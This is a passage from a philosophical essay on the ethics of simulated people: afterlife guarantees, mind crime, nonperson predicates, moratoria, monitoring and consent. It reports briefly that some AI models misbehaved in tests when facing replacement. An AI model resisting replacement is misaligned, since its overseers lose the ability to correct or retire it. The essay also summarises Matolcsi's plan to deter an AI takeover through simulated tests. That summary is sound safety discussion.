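Greene argues that running simulations might get us switched off. If we are in a simulation and start running our own, our simulators' computer has to run those too. If our simulated people also run simulations, and so on, the demand on that computer grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a program like that. Simulators could instead change our world so that our computers failed or we lost interest, but Greene points out that this would spoil their results if they were using us to research human history.

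Greene illustrates the choice with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To stop simulations from nesting endlessly, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is unsimulated, because she would see the results, and −1 if she is simulated, because it would kill her. Not running it has a value of 0 either way.

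Margaret's simulations have the same reasons as she does, so they will probably decide as she does. If she runs the program, the original Margaret probably ran it too, and she is then almost certainly one of the millions of simulations. If her chance of being simulated is 99 per cent, running the program has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98, so she shouldn't run it according to evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, running it looks more dangerous the more sure she is that she will, and some causal theorists conclude that the theory has no stable answer for her. Greene thinks she clearly shouldn't run it.

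If Margaret holds back for reasons that the original Margaret also had, then the original held back too, and there are no simulated Margarets. She can conclude that she isn't simulated and is in no danger of being terminated. A civilisation that followed her example would get the same reassurance, but by Flynn's reasoning it would also lose its hope of an afterlife, because the reassurance comes from evidence that nobody is simulating it.

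We know less than Margaret does. Our simulators might allow several levels of simulation, or not mind the extra resources they use. Greene replies that scientists shouldn't run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He says that if the safety review for the Large Hadron Collider had found even a 0.001 per cent chance of disaster, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to continue. But the danger also depends on how likely we are to be simulated, and Greene relies on Bostrom's claim that we should be most confident that we are simulated when we are about to run simulations ourselves. If Thomas is right that this doesn't follow, there is less reason for both Greene's fear and Flynn's hope.

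Greene considers whether termination might send us to paradise. He says that good reasons to believe this would be "an important and exciting asymmetry" between Margaret's case and ours, but that for now the idea resembles speculative theology. Flynn's guarantee is meant to supply such a reason. If simulators commonly promised their people an afterlife, the end of our world might only be a move to a better one. But our only evidence would be our own promise, which is very weak evidence on which to risk everyone's life.

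Keeping the promise might even make our simulation more likely to be terminated, because our simulators' computer would have to run every afterlife we provided. Passing a law that requires an afterlife, without simulating anyone, would add almost no computation. But it would be poor evidence of what other civilisations do for their simulated people, because it is easy to promise an afterlife when there is nobody to provide it for.

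## Whether to fix the rules before any simulation is run

An afterlife is easy to promise before any simulated people exist, which may be a good reason to promise it that early. While Ana works as a clerk, the company has a reason to keep her running. Once her job or the forecast she is part of ends, running her only costs the company money. If it hasn't promised her anything by that point, it is unlikely to do so.

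Ana can't negotiate before the simulation is run, because she doesn't exist yet. She can negotiate only once she is running, when the company already controls her surroundings, her speed and whether she is stopped mid-sentence. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves a person's identity, people could hire somebody to protect their interests before they are scanned, as the emulated schoolteacher could have done. The law already protects some subjects who can't negotiate. Bostrom points out that in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods must have a licence.

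Rules would also be easier to pass early on, because no company would yet have revenue to defend. If a strict law looked likely to pass when a million simulated people already existed, every company that couldn't afford to comply would have a reason to finish its projects quickly and delete the inhabitants before the law took effect.

### People whom nobody meant to create

An AI that simulated people to find out what humanity wants, as Flynn feared, would be an example of mind crime, a term that Bostrom introduced. (Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses it more broadly, for any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*.)

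Yudkowsky explains in his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates* how an AI could create a simulated person by accident. An AI that deals with people will try to predict them, as astronomers try to predict the planets. Early astronomers used circles upon circles, which looked little like the real solar system. Later models followed each planet from moment to moment, and were so accurate that irregularities in the path of Uranus revealed Neptune. The most accurate model of a person might also be the most lifelike, and might be detailed enough to be a person itself. If the AI used its model of the schoolteacher to predict whether she would call herself conscious, the model would output "yes" for much the same reasons that she would say it.

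Anyone making predictions tries many hypotheses and drops the ones that fail. Yudkowsky writes that if the hypotheses are people, an AI might create trillions of them "who die when they are disproven".

An article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, lists other ways for this to happen. An AI might imagine alien civilisations in detail, or imagine future versions of itself while deciding how to change its own design. An efficient program for managing memory might be conscious. Even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. The AI could also create far more models than there are people alive, because it might consider many possibilities for each person.

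A good model may not need to be a person, though. An AI could list the answers the schoolteacher might give, with a probability for each, without simulating any particular version of her. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows whether this would prevent consciousness, since the abstract parts of a model are still parts of a running computation. So we can't rule the danger out, but his reply doesn't show that it is likely. An AI could probably predict Ana's vote from her age, her address and how she voted last time, and would have a reason to model her in more detail only if the extra accuracy were worth the processing. The danger seems greatest with questions like Flynn's, because it is hard to imagine using statistics alone to predict what humanity would want after long reflection.

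Guaranteeing discarded people a good ending is a poor remedy for this, and it would be better not to create them. Just storing a trillion of them could take up to three trillion petabytes, and giving each one thirty years of retirement would leave the AI little time for anything else.

### A test for what is certainly not a person

Yudkowsky therefore proposed a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. Yudkowsky later described it as having two possible answers, "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know". The test may answer "Don't know" about any number of programs that aren't people, but it must never clear one that is. If we write 0 for "Definitely not a person" and 1 for "Don't know", a test *N* is safe if, for every program *x*,

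$$N(x)=0\;\Rightarrow\; x\text{ is not a person}$$

An AI could use several of these tests and run any program that at least one of them cleared. This would let it run more programs, but every test would have to be safe, because a single faulty test could clear a program that contains a person.

The idea is attractive because it doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, only a reliable way to tell that certain programs lack it. A test that always returns "Don't know" is perfectly safe, but it would prevent the AI from running anything. A better test would presumably clear the Imperial College epidemic model. It would be harder to clear programs that model people well enough to be useful.

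The Arbital article explains why this is likely to be hard. Nobody can clear a broad class of programs once and for all. Even a model of gravity could contain a person, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could act as a computer that runs one. An AI that can't model people directly will look for the next best way, which might create a person that the test doesn't recognise. One reader of the article, Bogdan Butnaru, pointed out that the test is a program too, and might create a mind while examining one. We couldn't use the test to check itself first, because that would mean running it. Another reader, Phil Goetz, complained that the article switches between "sapient" and "sentient", which matters because a test that looks only for sapience would clear a simulated dog in pain.

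One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why a well-meaning AI couldn't solve the problem for us. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Asking it to predict what we would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought has the same problem. So we can't leave this question to the AI, though we might leave it the question of how long an afterlife should be.

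If no such test is ready in time, the Arbital article suggests that an AI might store the possible people it creates instead of discarding them, and try to make sure they are happy or at least not suffering. This would be a very limited guarantee of a good ending, and someone could write it into the AI's instructions without knowing which programs are people. The article also lists the option of ignoring mind crime for now, on the grounds that the whole future of humanity matters more. Yudkowsky allows that someone could argue this, but says anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this option too.

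### Balthasar and the genie

Most rules need enforcers, who might also harm or neglect Ana. Chomanski's paper is mainly about this problem. It begins with the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. Ana is vulnerable to the company if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only the company can provide it, and the company is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and allows for degrees. Ana is less vulnerable if ten independent firms could run her, if she has less need for what the company provides, or if the company may refuse her only for certain reasons. A good-ending guarantee limits the company's freedom to refuse. A right to take her file elsewhere would give her more firms to choose from.

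In Chomanski's first thought experiment, a man called Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also put a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change the child's mood, intelligence and personality by remote control, or kill the child instantly. The device can't be removed, even when the child grows up. But everyone, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is morally permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it.

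In the second case, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy cruelty, so accepting would clearly be wrong. Appointing inspectors wouldn't help, because they would be cruel too. Real people are somewhere between the two cases. Chomanski concludes that whether we may create simulated people depends largely on how we can expect those with power over them to behave.

A good-ending guarantee would be unnecessary in the first world and useless in the second. Some political philosophers would object even to the first world. In the republican tradition, which Chomanski discusses and Philip Pettit did much to revive, someone with a kind master is still unfree because she depends on his goodwill. Chomanski's example avoids part of this worry by making Balthasar's goodwill completely reliable, but no law can make a company's goodwill that reliable.

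Chomanski is pessimistic about central authorities. If a government licensed simulators, people who stood to profit from the licences would try to control how it issued them. Several studies of child protection found that official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. The Animal Welfare Act in the United States leaves out farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Chomanski doubts that voters would follow the issue closely enough to correct such failures.

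He is more hopeful about competition. Simulated people who earned an income could pay agencies to protect them and switch if an agency served them badly. Agencies would look for neglected people, because each would be a potential customer. Countries could also compete to attract simulated people as taxpayers.

This might work well for the schoolteacher, who knows what she is and could earn real money. It wouldn't help Ana much while she is part of a forecast. She doesn't know that she is simulated, her wages are simulated too, and she can't leave unless the company releases her file. An agency that found her would need a court to order the release, so even a competitive system needs a basic law that applies to everyone. The poor record of child protection doesn't show that a market would do better, and Chomanski has no comparable evidence about protection agencies. He calls his proposals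 schematic.

For simulated animals, which can't hire anyone, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He notes that these plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to simulators might help limit this. A law could let outsiders sue for Ana in the same way, but it would have to exist before the company deleted her.

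### Reasons to wait

The first lawmakers would know very little about the people they were trying to protect. They might guarantee everyone a thousand years in a replica of their home town, which could become unbearable after a century. They might insist on a separate afterlife for each copy of a person when the copies would rather merge. Worse, they might be wrong about which programs are conscious. If nobody could change the law afterwards, companies might legally delete conscious people for centuries, or spend fortunes on retirement for programs that felt nothing.

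People argued about early commitment in response to a strange proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its aims, then spreads through space. Matolcsi wants our descendants to simulate many societies that try to build such an AI but end up with a hostile one that takes over. If the simulated AI leaves the humans alive and free, the simulators will reward it with ten real planets. An AI that took over our world couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might decide that sparing one planet was a good bet.

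These simulations might contain a lot of suffering, so Matolcsi adds a rule that everyone in them must eventually be glad to have been created. He would prefer the simulated humans to feel nothing, or to be played by consenting actors. If neither is possible, they should get an afterlife so good that even those who suffered badly end up grateful.

Matolcsi hoped people would commit to this now, because the AI needs a reason to believe that successful civilisations run such tests. Buck Shlegeris replied that they should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument later, and to carrying out the plan if it still seems good. He worried that acausal trade, meaning bargains between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's behaviour, could be dangerous, and he saw no need to make such strong commitments in that area.

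Wei Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, because nothing we do today would bind people in the distant future. He compared it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. He also thought it odd to want to overrule one's later self, who will have learned more about the world.

Matolcsi answered that he wanted to bind himself because his motives would change. He is now afraid for the people he loves and would happily give up planets to save them, but after a million years of safety he might prefer to keep the planets. He also thought that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of a future fortune on action figures would usually keep the promise. Wei Dai replied that such a small share seems trivial to us because extra money matters less as we get richer, and that it would be a much bigger sacrifice for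 someone who valued every additional planet equally.

Our later selves may well be wiser, as Wei Dai says, but Matolcsi is right that they may also care less. Ana has more to fear than Matolcsi, because after fifteen years the company may know much more about what is good for her, but it will also be the one paying for it. A court can make the company keep its promise for thirty years whatever it then wants, so Wei Dai's objection is not much of a threat to an ordinary law. But it is a serious problem for a civilisation that promises afterlives lasting thousands of years, because there is no court above it.

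### Keeping the rule open to change

Suppose lawmakers guarantee everyone a thousand years in a shared afterlife, and forty years later the inhabitants find it unbearable. If the rule is fixed, the inhabitants have to stay for the rest of the thousand years unless the rule lets them leave. If lawmakers can revise the rule, they can improve the afterlife, but they can also cut the thousand years to ten when money is short. If they had promised only to think carefully later, they might design something better in year forty, but people whose simulations ended in year twenty would already be gone.

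A promise to decide later helps Ana only if nobody deletes her in the meantime. People who want to wait should therefore support at least one rule now, a temporary ban on destroying anyone's last saved state. The ban requires storage and carries risks, because a stolen file could end up with someone who wants to torture her. But unlike a deletion, keeping her can be undone later if it turns out to be a mistake.

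The simplest way to wait is not to create any simulated people. Chomanski objects that a complete ban would give up whatever good simulated people might bring and might leave the work of creating them to unscrupulous people on a black market. A moratorium with an end date would give up less, though it wouldn't prevent a black market.

Matolcsi eventually offered a weaker commitment, to carry out his plan if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they did in 2024. This lets him withdraw if he learns something important, but not just because he has lost interest. A rule for simulators could work similarly. Lawmakers could change the terms freely for people who don't exist yet. Anyone already being simulated would keep the old terms unless she accepted new ones, or unless an independent guardian accepted them for her when she couldn't decide. New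 evidence about what is good for simulated people would count as a reason for change, but the price of processors would not. Because companies would save money on cheaper afterlives, they would probably conclude that these were better for everyone, so someone else would have to judge the evidence.

### What a thousand extra years would cost

If an afterlife year takes as much processing as a year of ordinary life, adding 1,000 subjective years to an 80-year life multiplies the processing by

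$$\frac{80+1{,}000}{80}=13.5$$

A processing budget that would have been enough for a million people is now enough for about 74,000. Anyone who thinks happy lives are worth creating will count the absence of the other 926,000 as a large loss. A ten-year afterlife multiplies the processing by only 1.125, so the same budget would be enough for about 889,000 people.

If the company knows the rule before it runs any simulation, it can simulate fewer people or none. If the law passes after a million people have lived their 80 years and used up the budget, the company owes another 12.5 times what it has already spent. It would very likely go bankrupt and then be unable to run anyone's afterlife.

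The company might try to reduce its yearly bill with slow retirement, running the afterlife at a thousandth of normal speed. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, which is probably optimistic, that whoever runs the afterlife fails and nobody takes over.

| | Normal speed | One thousandth of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
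| Processing needed at any moment for a million people | That of a million people | That of 1,000 people |
| Chance that the afterlife runs to the end | About 90 per cent | Practically zero |
| Average subjective years received | About 950 | About 10 |

A slow afterlife would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million to have the same 90 per cent chance of finishing. It also might not be cheaper, because the company has to store everyone however slowly they run. If storing a person for a year costs 1 per cent as much as running her at normal speed, a million years of storage costs ten times as much as all the processing.

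The same reasoning favours running the simulation fast. At a thousand times normal speed, the whole afterlife would take a single calendar year, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of the company going bankrupt during it, though the company would need all the money at once. But if the designers had made a mistake, the inhabitants might live with it for decades before anyone outside noticed and could correct it.

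### Money set aside and ways around the rule

The company could pay for Ana's afterlife before it starts simulating her. Governments sometimes similarly require mine owners to post a bond for restoring the land before digging starts. If independent trustees held Ana's money and had the right to move her to another firm, she could survive the company's bankruptcy.

The trustees would still have to guess what processing will cost. If it costs twice what they expected, the money will pay for 500 years instead of 1,000. The rule should specify in advance whether Ana then gets fewer years, slower ones or simpler surroundings, because otherwise the trustees will decide when the money is already running out. Any government with a deficit would also be tempted to take money from a large fund for people who can't vote.

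A company that didn't want to pay might claim that Ana was a scripted character, or redesign its clerks so that they fell just outside the legal definition of a person. It might also run them secretly. Chomanski thinks secrecy would be hard to maintain, because brain emulation would probably need a lot of staff and equipment, and protection agencies might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. Monitoring could reveal a large simulated world, but it wouldn't reveal people inside an AI's predictions, because the AI would use a lot of energy anyway. The AI's staff might not know the people were there either.

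The company could also move abroad. If one country requires the thousand-year afterlife and its neighbour requires nothing, firms in the neighbouring country can produce the same forecast with about 7 per cent of the processing. Chomanski says countries might weaken their definitions of abuse to attract research, and admits he isn't sure how to prevent it. His proposal that countries compete for simulated residents doesn't solve the problem, because the company decides where Ana starts and she can't move until she knows there is somewhere else to go.

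The stricter country could ban its companies and agencies from buying forecasts from simulations without a guarantee. This would work only if they couldn't buy the same forecasts through a middleman, and armies would be tempted to try. A smaller guarantee would be easier to defend. The ten-year afterlife increases the processing needed by 12.5 per cent, which some firms might accept to keep their customers, but hardly any would accept an increase of 1,250 per cent. Countries would find it easier to agree before any of them had an industry to protect.

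### Inspecting a computation that nobody can read

An inspector can check on Ana only if the company's computer shows what is happening to her. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so that only someone with the key can read the result. This is currently far slower than ordinary computing, but a company that could afford it could run a simulated world that looked like random numbers to anyone without the key.

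Encryption can also protect simulated people. Chomanski reports Anders Sandberg's suggestion that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware could help protect emulations from interference. Whether encryption helps Ana depends on who has the key. If she has it, the company can't read her thoughts and will find it much harder to change them to suit itself. If only the company has it, nobody else can find out how it treats her.

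Cryptographers have methods for proving that a computer ran a particular program correctly while keeping the data secret. A company might use them to show that it ran Ana for thirty subjective years, or that it still has her file, without revealing her thoughts. It couldn't prove that there isn't another Ana suffering on a machine it hasn't mentioned. It also couldn't prove that the Ana it runs isn't suffering, because nobody knows how to define suffering as a property of a program. Nonperson predicates face much the same difficulty. The ban on simulated hells may therefore be the hardest promise to check, even though keeping it takes the fewest resources.

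If good companies can easily prove that they keep their promises, inspectors might assume that a company that refuses to do so has something to hide. That assumption would be reasonable for promises about duration and storage, but less fair to a community of emulated people who run themselves and want privacy.

Suppose the company goes bankrupt and the key is lost while a million people are still running behind the encryption. The authorities can't see whether those people are happy or suffering terribly, so they can't tell whether switching off the computers would be a mass killing or a mercy. A law passed at that point couldn't help them decide. To help, a law would have had to require the company to deposit a copy of the key with an independent trustee before it started anyone.

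## The rules proposed so far and the standing each gives simulated people

A trustee who held the key could protect Ana for centuries without asking her what she wanted. She would then be a ward, someone whose interests a guardian looks after. Some proposed rules for digital minds give her less standing than a ward, treating her only as a possible sufferer whose pain counts against whatever the company does to her. Others treat her at least partly as a holder of rights, who can refuse what the company plans for her and hold it to its obligations to her.

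These differences matter most when the company wants to delete her painlessly. If only her suffering counts, nobody has grounds to object. A guardian would object if she had good years ahead. If she has rights, the decision is hers, even if a guardian thinks she has lived long enough.

The ability to suffer and legal standing don't always go together. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 publications and found wide agreement that some artificial entities could one day deserve moral consideration, most often because they might be sentient or conscious. It also mentions that in 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia, which hardly anyone believes can feel anything. Ana, by contrast, might be able to suffer but have no legal standing.

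### A ban until 2050

The strictest proposal would prevent Ana from existing. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering by giving enormous numbers of animals nervous systems that let them suffer. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons, and that artificial consciousness could add a huge amount that would be impossible to undo. Nobody can calculate that risk, he says, because we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering. He wants research on artificial suffering to be funded in the meantime. Depending on the results, the ban could end early, continue past 2050 or give way to finer rules about which kinds of experience anyone may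 create.

Metzinger holds that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, and that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. So his proposal treats Ana as a possible sufferer. Promising her an afterlife probably wouldn't change his mind much, because 300 happy years don't prevent the 30 painful ones.

He also sets out four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, for example, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. Engineers could prevent the suffering by blocking any one of these conditions. That might be a good way to design a machine that runs a power station, but an emulation with no sense of self would hardly reproduce the schoolteacher.

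Metzinger's ban applies only to people who act "knowingly", so it doesn't cover accidents. In Popular Science's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg considers whether a simulation of health policy could accidentally produce sentient life. He thinks this is less likely than someone creating it on purpose, but says it wouldn't surprise him if it could happen in principle. A health economist who had never considered the possibility wouldn't be breaking the ban, and one who had would have a reason not to look into it.

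The ban also does not cover a simulated person who already exists. Suppose a laboratory ignores the ban, and inspectors find Ana running in 2035. If the inspectors aim only to reduce suffering, they have no reason to keep her and some reason to delete her painlessly, since she may suffer later.

Metzinger himself sees other difficulties. Pain that a system can't switch off might make it learn faster, so companies could have a commercial reason to create it. The research he recommends to help prevent artificial suffering might also produce the first case of it.

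*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error. The paper describes him as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering, which is a stronger claim than he makes. He allows that machines might suffer in ways we couldn't recognise, or that there might be no conscious machines for centuries, and he bases his case for a ban on this uncertainty.

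### Rules from animal research

Laboratories will probably emulate animals before they emulate people, and nobody will know for certain whether an emulated mouse can suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) therefore proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original has and treat it accordingly. A researcher who would have to give a mouse an anaesthetic before an operation would have to give an emulated mouse something equivalent.

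In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also argues for restraint because pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. Even if true, this is a point about the person doing the pinching. It would apply equally to a scripted mouse that felt nothing, so it doesn't give the emulated mouse any standing.

Bostrom has suggested adapting the "three Rs" of animal research to digital subjects. Researchers should replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods to lessen suffering. Replacement is easy to apply to the company, which should use a scripted character wherever one would do. Reduction is harder to apply because an experimenter could save one emulated mouse and restore it a thousand times. The licence application might truthfully list a single animal, but if every run has its own experiences, that mouse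 goes through a thousand experiments.

A company that borrowed these rules could also be free to delete its subjects, because the three Rs deal mainly with pain. *Killing in the Name of 3R?* encourages researchers to count an animal's death as a harm too, and to weigh it against the benefits of the experiment. It also describes a more demanding proposal by Angela Martin, who would treat animals like human research subjects who can't consent. Researchers could include them in harmless studies but couldn't kill them, even to spare them pain. If this proposal were extended to emulations, an emulated mouse would have the same protections.

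Sandberg's principle demands much more when the original is human. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he says that if we may not switch off a biological human in a certain condition, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Early human emulations might well go wrong, and some could wake up with severe mental illnesses. Sandberg warns that this might leave us with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources, contribute nothing further to the research and have no realistic chance of a cure. Unlike hospitals, laboratories could pause their patients until somebody found a cure, but somebody would have to keep looking for one.

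It isn't obvious why a human emulation should get so much more protection than a mouse if both can suffer. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* offers one answer in a discussion of experiments on human brain tissue grown in a dish. It argues that some such experiments might be legitimate even if the tissue is conscious, because absolute bans on harming or killing without consent usually protect only persons. Persons have capacities such as reasoning, autonomy and self-awareness, all of which Ana has. But the article adds that some people also require membership in our human community or participation in the social contract. The company could say that Ana has neither, although she does belong to a community, which is separate from ours because of the company.

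### Monitors that look for suffering

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a more technical safeguard, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent, in *Digital Suffering* (2022). It relies on Chalmers's argument that a digital mind organised like a human brain would have the same experiences. If he is right, we can learn from humans which functional states go with suffering and look for the same states in the digital mind. The proposal is to create only advanced digital minds that we can understand in this way, monitor them while they run, and stop them from entering the states that indicate suffering. The method suits emulations best because each one can be compared with a brain. Saad and Bradley think it is morally risky to create digital minds in other ways.

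A biological naturalist would reject the first step and think the simulated people being monitored aren't conscious. For anyone who accepts it, the harder problem is deciding when a monitor should step in. If it acts at every sign of suffering, Ana can't grieve for her mother. If it acts only in cases of agony, somebody has to choose the threshold, and the proposal doesn't require that person to be Ana. A monitor that followed her instructions, including an instruction to leave her grief alone, would give her some say in how the company treats her. No setting would stop the company from deleting her while she was enjoying lunch, because the monitor would detect no suffering.

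### Consent, storage and a spokesperson

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) contains the most detailed list of proposals. Bostrom and Shulman offer its dozens of claims and recommendations very tentatively, and say they aren't ready to endorse them with confidence. One is that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. Applied to simulated people, this rule would end the company's forecasting business, because Ana is capable of informed consent but doesn't know that she is simulated, and telling her would spoil the forecast.

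This gives Ana a right to refuse, but Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough to protect her. A company could design a mind sure to agree, or copy someone unusually obliging. Suppose one clerk in ten thousand is willing to work eighteen hours a day for nothing. Once the company finds her, it has little reason to employ the others, and soon nearly all its clerks are copies of her, all of whom have agreed to the terms. Bostrom and Shulman therefore add that we should try not to make minds that will probably be miserable, even if they would be glad we had made them. This rule treats the obliging clerk partly as a ward, because it protects her from something she would accept.

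They also suggest that if somebody changes a digital mind, a saved earlier version of it could observe the effects and then approve or veto the change. For example, if a company edited Ana to enjoy overtime, a version of her saved last year could judge the edit. That would be a useful check, although it might overrule the present Ana, who may sincerely want to stay as she is.

A good-ending guarantee mostly concerns how a life ends, while Bostrom and Shulman set a standard for the whole life. They say digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time above the point where experience is neither good nor bad, and should never be far below it. With her disease and her 300-year afterlife, Ana would be above that point for 91 per cent of her 330 years. But she would also spend thirty years at −5, however long her afterlife lasted.

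Bostrom and Shulman come closest to a good-ending guarantee when they discuss storage. They say developers of today's most advanced AIs should keep enough information to reconstruct them, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. Ideally, developers would save the complete state of every run when it ends. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on this. If storing Ana for a year cost 1 per cent as much as running her for a year, 0.1 per cent of the budget for her fifteen years as a clerk would store her for only eighteen months.

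If saving every final state is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving whatever is needed to compute it again, including the original model, the random numbers and everything users typed. But to recover Ana as she was on her deathbed, the company would have to run her life again from the beginning, including all thirty years of the disease. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so on their view the company would double her suffering in order to make up for it.

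Storage would also let developers compensate AIs later. Developers may have to restrict an early AI for public safety if its aims turn out to be wrong, and they may owe it something for those restrictions. They may also owe something to an AI whose aims are right and that does a lot of good. If they store both, they can compensate them once it is safe. Safety is a reason to delay compensation for a dangerous AI, but not for a harmless clerk.

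Bostrom and Shulman also propose that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, part-time at first and with more independence later. Eventually there might be something like a child protection service for computers. They imagine an inspector, itself a digital mind, that could examine everything on a private machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of the visit so that no secrets got out. This inspector would be in much the same position as Hanson's temporary copies, so someone might need to check how it was treated.

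A representative of this kind would treat Ana as a ward, since she wouldn't choose the representative and couldn't dismiss them. Bostrom and Shulman thought in 2023 that calls for regulation would be premature, which would mean delaying Flynn's laws. They also thought the most ethical companies shouldn't adopt rules so burdensome that they fell behind their competitors.

The nearest existing practice applies to AI models, and nobody knows whether these can be wronged at all. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the learned numbers that define a model, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it had released to the public and any model it put to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record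 their preferences about future models, though not to act on those preferences. Its reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones and, most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. But storage alone doesn't give a model any benefit it might get from running. The weights also contain less than the final states that Bostrom and Shulman would like developers to save. They don't record what happened to a model while it was in use, a little as Ana's file from her first day at work wouldn't record what happened to her afterwards.

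### The same terms for human subjects

The company accepts that Ana might be someone it can wrong when it guarantees her a good ending. It then has to explain why it offers her only a pleasant retirement.

The company could keep its promise exactly without ever asking Ana a question. She would have the disease for thirty years, and nobody would tell her why. Then she would get 300 pleasant years in a place that somebody else designed.

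It also matters whom the company makes the promise to, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. If the company promises a regulator that it will give everyone thirty years of retirement, it can ask the regulator in a bad year to reduce that to ten. The regulator can agree without Ana's consent, and she may not even know about the promise. A law like Flynn's could give her a claim of her own, but only if it let her, or someone acting for her, sue the company.

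A guarantee can also turn into a price for ill-treatment. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that the parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy. A company that owes 75 extra years of afterlife for every thirty years of bone disease might likewise come to see the disease as something it can pay for, and include the afterlife in its quote to customers. A high enough price would still make the disease rarer, but the company would be treating Ana's disease as an expense when it should be considering whether it is allowed to give it to her.

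Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for other minds in similar circumstances. No ethics committee would approve a plan to secretly give a thousand people a painful bone disease, study them for thirty years and then move them to a beautiful clinic by the sea to live happily for the rest of their lives. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, begins by requiring voluntary consent and also says that subjects must be free to leave an experiment. The plan would violate both requirements, however good the clinic was.

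A real study had some of these features. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It deceived them about the purpose of the study and withheld penicillin after the drug became the standard treatment. The men received free meals, medical examinations and money towards their funerals. The funeral money was a promise about how things would end, and it did nothing to justify the study.

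Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them, and they think only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. The company can't point to Ana's psychology, because she thinks and feels as the hospital's patients do. It could reply that the patients would have been healthy without the study, whereas Ana wouldn't have existed. But if the hospital had bred its patients for the experiment, they wouldn't have existed without it either, and the experiment would look no better.

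The company could also say that it couldn't have asked Ana for consent before she existed. That is true, but newborn babies can't consent either, so the rules for research on them are stricter. A parent or guardian has to agree, and the study generally has to involve little risk unless it might help the baby.

Some terms would pass the test. Suppose the schoolteacher agrees before her death to take part in an unpleasant study as an emulation. The researchers tell her what it involves, let her stop whenever she likes, and offer her a long and comfortable retirement afterwards as thanks. An ethics committee might worry that the retirement was too tempting to refuse, but it could at least consider the proposal. Her ending would be as pleasant as Ana's, but unlike Ana, she would have been informed and free to leave.

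### When a mistake is costly either way

Giving simulated people the rights of human research subjects could also be a serious mistake if they turn out to feel nothing. Schwitzgebel calls this problem the full rights dilemma in a 2023 paper of that name. It arises for any system that might be a person but might also fall far short of one. If we give such systems full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may do terrible wrongs to people.

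Suppose a fire breaks out in the building where the company runs Ana and nineteen other simulated people, and a firefighter has time to save either the computers or a trapped technician. Saving the technician would let twenty people die if the simulated people are conscious, but saving the computers would let a man die to save only hardware if they aren't. Counting each simulated person as a tenth of a person doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the twenty would count as two people and she would still save the computers. If the chance that they are conscious really is 10 per cent, there would be a 90 per cent chance that she let the man die for nothing.

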